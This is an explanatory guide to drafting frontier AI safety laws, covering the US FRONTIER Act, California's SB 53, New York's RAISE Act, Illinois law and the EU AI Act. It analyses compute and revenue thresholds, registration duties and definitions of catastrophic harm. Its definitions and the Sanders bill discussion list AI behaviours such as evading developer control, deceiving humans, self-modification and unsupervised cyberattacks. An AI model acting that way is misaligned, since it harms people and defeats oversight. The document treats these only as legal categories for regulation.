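# Drafting AI safety legislation: provisions on incident reporting, evaluation and liability

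## What does a statutory duty contain that a call for regulation lacks?

AI safety legislation consists of laws and bills that aim to prevent mass casualties, large cyberattacks and similar harm by placing legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI systems. Nearly all of it dates from 2024 or later. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted such laws, and members of the US Congress have introduced a federal bill. The duties that recur in these texts and the debate around them are reporting dangerous incidents to a public authority, evaluating models, and paying for harm.

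Public calls for AI safety laws usually state an aim, such as that labs should be transparent or that somebody independent should test the models. But to rule against a company, a court needs a text that establishes who had to do what, by what date, and what happens if they fail to do it. Much of the disagreement about AI law surfaces only when somebody tries to write that text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found wide agreement that developers should publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. It found much less agreement on definitions and scope, which have delayed legislation before.

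### Bills, statutes and the technical terms in them

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A regulation is a rule that a government agency writes under a power granted by statute. A provision is a clause of a statute that creates, limits or enforces a legal duty or right. A text is only a bill, and binds nobody, until the legislature has passed it and the president or governor has had the chance to sign or veto it.

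Model bills and discussion drafts come even earlier. A model bill is a complete draft law that an organization publishes for any legislature to adapt and introduce. A discussion draft is bill text that legislators circulate for comment before anyone has introduced it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act "to solicit feedback from stakeholders, experts, and the public" (quoted in Gizmodo, *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*). In July they introduced a bill that supplies legislative text for one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In a statement from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving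 the text between the draft and the bill.

The worked example below comes from that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill identifies the companies it covers through a series of definitions, each narrower than the last. The first, "artificial intelligence", comes from existing federal law, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. This definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, including spam filters. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A frontier model is a foundation model above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A frontier developer has trained or started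 to train such a model, and a large frontier developer also passes tests of revenue and AI spending.

Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's consent. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or a tendency to break into computer networks on its own.

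Drafters also rely on a few verbs with settled effects. "Shall" creates a duty, "may" grants a permission or a power, and "may not" forbids. In a definition, "means" closes the list and "includes" normally leaves it open. The choice between "shall" and "may" can decide whether another part of the statute works. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general may opt in to receive reports, and only those who have opted in may sue. They opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that the bill would create. But the bill provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write the opt-in procedures. An Under Secretary who wanted to keep the states out could write none, and the states would then have to persuade a court that they can opt in anyway.

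### From a demand to a duty: registering frontier developers

Section 4(k) of Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act turns the demand that government should know who is building frontier AI into statutory language. The table breaks the clause into the parts of a complete duty. A statute can omit some of these parts, but someone will then have to fill the gaps in litigation.

| Part of the duty | Section 4(k) | What a court could not do without it |
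|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | A large frontier developer | Decide whether the company in front of it had any duty |
| Trigger (the fact or date that brings the duty into force) | Enactment of the law, or the day on which the developer first qualifies | Tell whether a company founded later owes the duty |
| Required act | Have a current disclosure statement on file, and pay a fee, before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Identify what the company failed to do |
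| Recipient | The Under Secretary | Reject the defence that a blog post was enough |
| Contents | Names, addresses, owners, three points of contact | Treat a one-line filing as defective |
| Deadline | One year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later; renewal every year, or sooner on a material change or the transfer of a frontier model | Fix the day on which delay became a violation |
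| State of mind | No wording | Know whether an honest mistake counts |
| Exceptions | None for filing; the public list omits contact details | Excuse a company that the legislature meant to spare |
| Enforcer | The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in | Hear a case, since nobody would have clear authority to bring one |
| Penalty | $10,000 for each day of noncompliance | Order the company to pay |
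| Power to update | The Under Secretary may raise the size and compute thresholds by regulation | Apply a new threshold that Congress had not itself enacted |

The deadline is the easiest part to test, because applying it requires no expert witness. Suppose the president signs the bill on 1 March 2027. A company that already qualifies must have its statement on file by 1 March 2028. A company that first qualifies on 1 June 2027 has the same deadline, because its 90 days run out in August and the later date applies. One that first qualifies on 1 February 2028 has until 1 May 2028.

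The core of the clause is a prohibition under which a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a model while its statement is missing, so training during that time is unlawful. If the wording were "shall file" instead, a late company would breach a paperwork duty, but its training would stay lawful. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, which excludes a company that keeps its best model for its own staff. That company would still be operating the model, on any ordinary reading of the word, so the prohibition would apply to it. The clause does not create a licensing requirement, because the Under Secretary receives the statement but has no power to refuse it.

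The filing meets less of the original demand than it appears to. From it, the government would learn who the company is, where it has offices, who owns it and whom to contact, but not which frontier models it has or is training. A developer must renew its statement when it sells a frontier model, but the renewed statement need not mention the model. The Under Secretary prescribes the "form and manner" of the filing and might add a field for models. A developer could object that the drafters expressly allowed the Under Secretary to demand additional information in incident reports but not in this filing. Other clauses fill part of the gap by requiring developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. Companies below the large tier do not have to register.

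A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only holders of 50 percent or more, and many listed companies have none. American securities law already makes most holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company disclose their stakes, which may be why the drafters required less of publicly traded developers.

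The registration clause also does not say whether a developer must know that the information it submits is false. It penalizes a developer that "submits false information", so a company that omits a former 5 percent shareholder through a clerical error would seem to owe $10,000 a day from the date of filing. Elsewhere in section 4, a developer breaks the law on false statements in its model reports only if it makes them "knowingly", and a good-faith exception protects it further. A judge might read a knowledge requirement into the registration clause, or might take "knowingly" in the neighbouring subsection as evidence that Congress left the word out here on purpose.

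The penalty comes to $3.65 million a year, which is small for the companies concerned. A developer enters the large tier only after spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or roughly $900,000 a day, so the penalty would add about 1 percent to the daily AI spending of the lowest spender in the tier. Section 4 also has a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation, counted daily, for any breach of the section, including its registration requirement. The text does not specify whether the smaller penalty replaces the larger or is added to it. Courts often let a specific clause displace a general one, which would favour the developer. The general clause matters in either case, because it is the one that lets the Attorney General ask for an injunction, a court order to comply.

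Some gaps look like accidents. The Under Secretary must set up the channel for incident reports within 180 days of enactment, but has no deadline for issuing the registration form or setting the fee. If neither existed when registration was due, developers would be banned from operating and have no way to lift the ban. The text dated 22 July 2026 also defines a frontier developer as one whose computing power meets the specifications in "subsection (l)", but the definitions section has no subsection (l) because its definitions are numbered. An earlier version presumably used letters, since l is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition. The same error recurs in the clause that lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds. A judge would very likely correct the error, but a company facing a large penalty would still have its lawyers argue the point.

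### A promise with dates: the White House accord

Six companies have made commitments on some of the same subjects without a statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. An executive order told agencies to use it, but the order cannot amend the definition in the US Code.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text with four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into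 law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that tried but missed that date would not have broken its commitment.

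The auditor pledge is firmer and has several parts of a duty: six named parties, an act and a deadline. However, Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The published commitments also don't specify what an auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company reads the result. A signatory could keep its promise by hiring a firm on 30 December for a two-week review of its policy documents. The FRONTIER Act sets rules on access, conflicts of interest and the contents of the report for its compliance audit, an outside check of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. If a signatory to the accord hires no one, no official can sue to enforce it. A consumer protection agency might try to treat the broken promise as deception, but it would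 have to prove that the promise misled people, which is harder than showing that a company missed a deadline.

The accord would take effect sooner than the bill. Its signatories are to have auditors under contract 93 days after signing, while the bill's audit and registration duties would begin at least a year after enactment, and the bill may never be enacted. The accord's larger weakness is that it binds only the companies that signed it, whereas a statutory definition covers any company from the day it qualifies, including one founded after the law was written.

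### Fixed numbers and open terms

More detail does not always make a statutory duty better. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance (a number, a date), from standards, which use an open term such as "reasonable" and leave the answer to whoever applies it. Most provisions mix the two. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research nonprofit METR, includes examples from SB 53, California's frontier AI law. A developer has a fixed number of days to report an incident. It must send summaries of its internal risk assessments every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", and it must give staff a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous warnings. The penalty depends on the "severity" of the violation, which is an open term, up to a fixed maximum of $1 million.

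A rule is easy to check and gives a company fair warning, but it goes out of date. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a compute threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them to cover those models. The $10,000 penalty has no updating clause, so inflation will reduce its real value until Congress acts.

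Rules also invite avoidance. Consider an investor who holds 12 percent of a private AI developer through three funds with 4 percent each. No fund reaches the 5 percent line, so if each is counted separately, the developer could leave all three out of its statement. The drafters guard against this with the word "beneficially", which directs a court to look past the formal holder to the person who really has the interest. The bill does not define the word, so a judge would probably borrow its meaning from securities law. This open term makes the fixed threshold harder to evade, but it creates some uncertainty for honest filers with complicated shareholdings.

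Standards cope better with change, but they leave someone other than the legislature to decide what counts as compliance. The FRONTIER Act holds the safeguards of the very largest developers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same model, and the developer cannot know beforehand which one it will get. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" if they follow neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard, and the European Commission judges what is adequate. Kodama and Chen cite Commission guidance that such providers may face more requests for information, so the open term can mean extra work even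 for a company that meets it.

California's SB 53 takes a middle course. It requires large frontier developers to write and publish a frontier AI framework describing their own procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to comply with it or face a penalty. Letting developers write the specific commitments spares the legislature from fixing technical detail it does not understand well, but it also lets a developer reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less.

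The argument for leaving so much open is that nobody yet has the evidence to settle it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma for legislatures: acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this account, SB 53 is partly a way to produce evidence that later laws can use. The report lists choices that California faces in implementing the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. The first choice comes close to deciding who owes the duty at all. Leaving these choices until after enactment gives the officials who implement SB 53 a considerable share in shaping the law.

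### The main texts in December 2026

Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in September 2024 and signed SB 53, which is now in force, in September 2025. Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026, when bills in Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630) were at earlier stages, according to CSIS. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The code of practice for general-purpose models has applied to its signatories since August 2025, with Commission enforcement due from August 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's revised 2024 Product Liability Directive into national law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a bill. It was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and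 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. The model bills of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

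## Which developers and models does the law cover?

The American texts limit coverage to a few companies by setting one threshold for the computation used to develop a model and another for the size of the company. Some also tie the duty to a territory. The computation threshold is more than 10^26 operations in the California, New York and Illinois laws and in the FRONTIER Act. It matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of models above that threshold to report to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says "only a handful" of models have crossed the threshold so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over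 200 by 2030.

### Counting the operations

California's SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single addition or multiplication. The definition covers both formats in which chips store numbers, so a developer cannot avoid it by training with whole numbers.

Engineers usually estimate the total number of training operations as 6 × the number of parameters (the model's weights) × the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. One with 400 billion parameters and 15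 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10^25, about a third of the threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25. The definitions do not prescribe a formula, so a developer could also count operations from its hardware logs. The two methods may put a model near the threshold on different sides of it.

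Developers now do a lot of training after the first long run. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 counts the computation used for all of this toward the total, along with that used for other material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the other texts have similar provisions. If a first run takes 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 4 × 10^25, neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the combined 1.1 × 10^26 does. The clause prevents a developer from staying outside the law by splitting its training into stages. It also means that a model can become a frontier model after its release, so a developer that keeps training a released model needs to keep a running total.

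The clause leaves unclear whether some computation counts. During reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of attempts, most of which the developer discards. Generating them uses operations but changes no parameters. These operations probably count, since the training could not happen without them, but a developer just above the threshold would argue otherwise. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is a harder case because the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. The definitions do not mention the operations used to train the large model, and on a natural reading those operations do not count towards the small model's total.

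The texts also differ on when a company becomes a frontier developer. California's law covers a company that has started training and "intends to use" the required computing power, so it applies from the first day of a planned large run. The engrossed text of SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), which predates the governor's signature, refers to a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model but does not mention intention. On the first day no model has used 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that it has not yet begun to train a frontier model. That argument would probably fail, because it would leave "initiates" with no effect, and courts avoid such readings. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap.

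To be covered, a model must also be a foundation model, with broad training data and general output. A model trained only on DNA sequences may not qualify, whatever its size, even if it is useful for designing a pathogen.

### Revenue and spending

In the three states, every company that meets the compute test is a frontier developer and has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical". The main penalty clauses in California and Illinois name only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no civil penalty under those clauses if they breach their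 duties.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, classifies frontier developers by their revenue and AI-related development spending over 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Very large developers must also have their safeguards assessed by an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government.

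For the spending test, the bill counts money for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company books it as an expense or as an asset. A lab therefore cannot shrink its total by spreading the cost of a $2 billion computing cluster over many years. The list does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers. Many clusters are used for both development and serving customers, and the bill has no method for dividing their cost between the two.

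The period over which revenue is measured also affects which companies are covered. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 enters the states' upper tier on 1 January 2028, and can drop out after one poor year. The FRONTIER Act recalculates on the first day of every month, so a company can enter a tier sooner, but it uses a three-year total, so a single poor year does not remove the company.

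California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a developer can't avoid coverage by moving its sales into a sister company. California's definition of an affiliate covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The federal definition mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns a lab directly. A court might well refuse to read it that way, but a lab with little revenue of its own and a rich direct parent would have a serious argument that the parent's revenue doesn't count.

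An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used a different measure, the cost of training. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still says New York's law applies only above $100 million in compute costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, mentions no such test and explains that the final amendment, signed in March 2026, adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. Together with Latham & Watkins' comparison, this makes it very likely that the cost test is gone. Such a test weakens as hardware gets cheaper. If prices halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million and fall outside the law, although the resulting model would be just as capable. A cost test also needs a rule about whose prices count, because a company that owns its chips pays less than one that rents them.

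The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and puts the provider under its strictest duties for general-purpose models, regardless of revenue. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and Kodama and Chen describe a successful request as a waiver from the European AI Office. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would fall within the European presumption but outside all four American texts.

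### Where a model has to be

New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to Wiley. In the Illinois text, the words "in whole or in part in this State" appear in a registration clause. That clause is much like the federal one, which applies to developing, deploying and operating a model. California's definitions contain no territorial wording. Crowell & Moring conclude that the three laws apply to any developer whose models users in those states can access, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

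That conclusion is safe for a public chatbot, but less so for a Texas company that trains a model in Texas and lets only its own staff use it. If one of its engineers runs the model remotely from Chicago, the company may be operating it "in part" in Illinois. Without that engineer, it is hard to identify anything the company does in Illinois.

Congress draws its power here from the Constitution's commerce clause, so the FRONTIER Act covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Its definition of a foundation model also requires the model to be "made available or used" in such commerce. A developer might argue that this excludes a model still in training, because it is not yet available to anyone and nobody is using it. However, the wording about initiating training suggests that such a model is covered. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's duties depend on deployment in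 the EU, so they do not apply to a lab that keeps its best model for internal use outside the EU.

New York also exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Few universities could pay for a training run large enough to fall under the law, so the exemption matters mainly if costs fall or if a company and a university train a model together.

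### Three invented developers

Suppose three independent companies do business in all three states. The first is a pre-revenue lab that builds very large models and sells almost nothing. The second is a mid-sized lab that sells access to a model just over the threshold. The third is a software firm that earns its money from other business and fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

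| | Pre-revenue lab | Mid-sized lab | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^23, on top of another company's 2 × 10^26 |
| Revenue, last calendar year | $10 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| Revenue, last 36 months | $20 million | $600 million | $2 billion |
| AI spending, last 36 months | $6 billion | $1.8 billion | $200 million |
| California | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Probably not covered |
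| New York | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Unclear; large if covered |
| Illinois | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Probably not covered; large if it is |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer, not large | Large | Probably not covered; not large in any case |
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties if it deploys in the EU | Strictest duties if it deploys in the EU | Not covered as a provider of the model |

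The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a large developer only if it passes "both" a spending test and a revenue test. A lab that spent $40 billion but had only $20 million in revenue would therefore not need a framework, an audit or registration. This is partly defensible because a lab without customers has fewer ways to cause harm, but thieves can still steal its weights and its own staff can still misuse the model. Replacing "both" with "either" would cover the lab, along with many companies that pass only the revenue test.

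The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", and the definition could determine how the law classifies this lab. A billion dollars of investors' money, held at 4 percent interest, earns $120 million in three years. If that interest counts as revenue, the lab is a large frontier developer. Ordinary accounting separates interest from a technology company's revenue, while tax rules on gross receipts often include it.

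At $300 million a year, the mid-sized lab falls below the states' upper tier. The FRONTIER Act, however, would require it to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register, though it would be far short of the very large tier.

The software firm's fine-tuned model is a frontier model if the original training run counts regardless of who carried it out, and the definitions suggest that it does. The firm may still not be a frontier developer. California's definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the computing power, and the firm used a thousandth of the threshold. In Illinois a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those words could refer only to the firm's own training, which would exclude it, or to all the computing power that went into the model, which would include it. The FRONTIER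 Act has nearly the same phrase. A judge would probably choose the narrower reading, because under the broader one a hobbyist who adapts an open-weight frontier model on one rented machine would be a frontier developer. Wiley's summary of New York's definition refers simply to a person who has trained a frontier model, which gives the firm less basis for arguing that it is excluded. If New York or Illinois did cover the firm, its $700 million in sales would put it in the upper tier.

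The European Commission's guidelines address this case. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. The software firm used 0.05 percent. This rule is predictable but, like the narrow American reading, it does not cover a company that spends very little to strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model.

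### The case against compute, and scope by capability

That last example is one reason to doubt compute as a proxy for danger, and gains in training efficiency are another. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, and a newcomer could build a model with that ability that the American texts would not cover. Distillation has a similar effect. The definitions also count only training compute, although many models do better on hard problems when they run for longer before answering.

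The threshold also covers harmless models, since a developer can use 10^26 operations and still produce a weak model. Its great advantage is that regulators can apply it before training begins. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use, and an inspector can check the figure against chip purchases and electricity use. Nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until someone has trained it and tested it well.

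The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill on liability, tries to define frontier AI models by their abilities. A frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing the catastrophic harm for which the bill makes developers liable. The definition is circular because it relies on the same harm that the bill is meant to address.

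The bill covers models that are capable of causing a harm of a required size. The circularity of this definition matters little in a lawsuit after a disaster, because victims who prove that the model caused such a harm have also proved that it was capable of doing so. The definition is far less useful before a disaster, when a developer looking for insurance has to guess whether the bill applies to it. Copying the definition into a law on testing would create a worse problem, because a developer would have to test its model for dangerous abilities to learn whether it had a duty to test.

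The institute's bill still relies partly on compute. A frontier AI developer must also have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a figure printed in square brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. That run need not have produced the harmful model, so a leading lab is covered even for a small, cheaply trained model that can cause catastrophe, which SB 53's definition of a frontier model would exclude. A newcomer with an identical model is not covered, because it has never carried out a large run. The software firm would not be covered either, because the bill's "chain of development" includes companies that fine-tune a model only if they are frontier AI developers themselves.

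The same bill has an unusually wide territorial clause. The bill applies if a resident of the state suffers the harm, if any of the harm occurs there, or if anyone accessed the model from there. A drafting error weakens one of its exclusions. A model built and used for a single narrow task "is not a high-capability AI model", but the bill never defines that term. It defines "frontier AI model" instead.

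### Banning traits that might lead to superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, goes much further in defining its coverage by capability. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the act defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the first kind of system more broadly. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that equals people at half of all tasks would arguably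 meet the summary's wording but not the wording Stan reports. Neither version, as described, specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best expert in each field.

The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed characteristics is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names others, including a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

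Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which stated that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the ban's list. The piece concedes that lawyers could dispute whether a given speed-up "greatly" accelerates research. It cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. But the listed trait is either automating research or greatly accelerating it, so a prosecutor who proved automation would not also have to prove great acceleration.

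The bill's wording makes the charge hard to rebut. Deception is even easier to find than automated research, since a chatbot that bluffs in a card game has deceived a human. The word "possess" would extend the ban to a university with such a model on its servers. The sponsors may want much of this result, because they cited the abilities of current models as a reason for the bill. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and an ordinary spam filter has none of the reported traits. A narrower draft could set a measurable threshold for each ability, such as completing a stated share of a lab's research tasks without human help, but someone would have to design and update the test.

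The bill does use a compute threshold for its separate pause on advanced AI. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

### Who may change the numbers

A law with a fixed threshold needs a way to revise it. In New York and Illinois, the responsible office may only recommend amendments, in reports that begin in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively. California's Department of Technology must advise each year from 2027 on whether the definitions need changing. In all three states, the legislature must then pass a new law to make the change, which protects companies from sudden changes but may take years. The European Commission can raise or lower the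 10^25 figure itself, subject to objection by the Parliament and the member states.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary more power over the thresholds than the state offices have, but only to raise them. The Under Secretary must consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication and applies only to later obligations, so it cannot excuse an earlier violation.

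There is a case for delegating only the power to raise thresholds. If 200 models pass 10^26 operations by 2030, many of them may be unremarkable by then, and a higher threshold would exempt their developers. Lowering a threshold would impose duties on companies Congress never had in mind, and the drafters may have wanted Congress to vote on that. Increases are also risky, because so few companies are in the very large tier that a higher spending threshold could exempt one particular developer, which would have a strong reason to lobby for it.

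The bill's criteria can require a threshold below 10^26 operations, which the Under Secretary has no power to set. Each threshold must cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware can justify a higher threshold, because more companies can then afford a large training run. Better algorithms usually call for a lower one, because the same ability needs less computation. If the Under Secretary found in 2029 that models trained on 5 × 10^25 operations can help a novice build a biological weapon, the criteria would require a threshold below that figure, but the Under Secretary could only leave it at 10^26 and ask Congress to act.

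## How serious must the harm be?

Most of the duties that SB 53 places on developers who meet its thresholds apply only to what the statute defines as "catastrophic risks". A developer's frontier AI framework must address these risks, its reports on new models must summarize its assessments of them, and it may not make misleading statements about them.

California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, begins with "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to serious harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or leave over $1 billion worth of property damaged or lost. It must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

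- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Other legislatures have copied California's definition almost word for word. New York's 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the state's original text and adopted the California definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two. The FRONTIER Act keeps the structure and the numbers but changes the list.

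### How likely, and how closely connected

None of the American texts defines "foreseeable" or "material". The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. The American definition fixes the severity but leaves the probability open. Suppose a developer estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that someone will use its model in an attack that kills 60 people, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 of an attack that kills a million. The larger attack is the less material risk if only probability counts, but its expected death toll is over 150 times higher (10 a year against 0.06). SB 53 lets the developer choose the thresholds for assessing such risks, so the developer is the first to decide what is material.

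Because the definition concerns risk, it can apply when nobody has died. But if 500 people die in a way that no one could have foreseen, the developer can argue that the definition does not apply because no catastrophic risk ever existed.

A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being the main cause. If a group needs ten steps to make a nerve agent and a model solves the two that the group could not solve, the model has contributed materially. An early version of SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, had a stricter test. It covered harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. Applying that test would mean estimating how far the group could have got with textbooks and a search engine. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for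 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used "caused or materially enabled" instead.

New York's original RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), also used "caused or materially enabled", but it added a defense for cases in which a human inflicts the harm. In those cases, the harm could be attributed to the developer only if its activities were a substantial factor, reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm, and the human's conduct was foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities. Most claims about terrorism could have failed on the word "probable", because an attack is rarely a probable result of releasing a chatbot, even when it is foreseeable.

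### Counting people, property and incidents

SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together and requires more than 50 in total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The Future of Life Institute's model strict liability bill counts them separately and requires 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, so a disaster with 90 deaths and 450 injuries would meet neither test.

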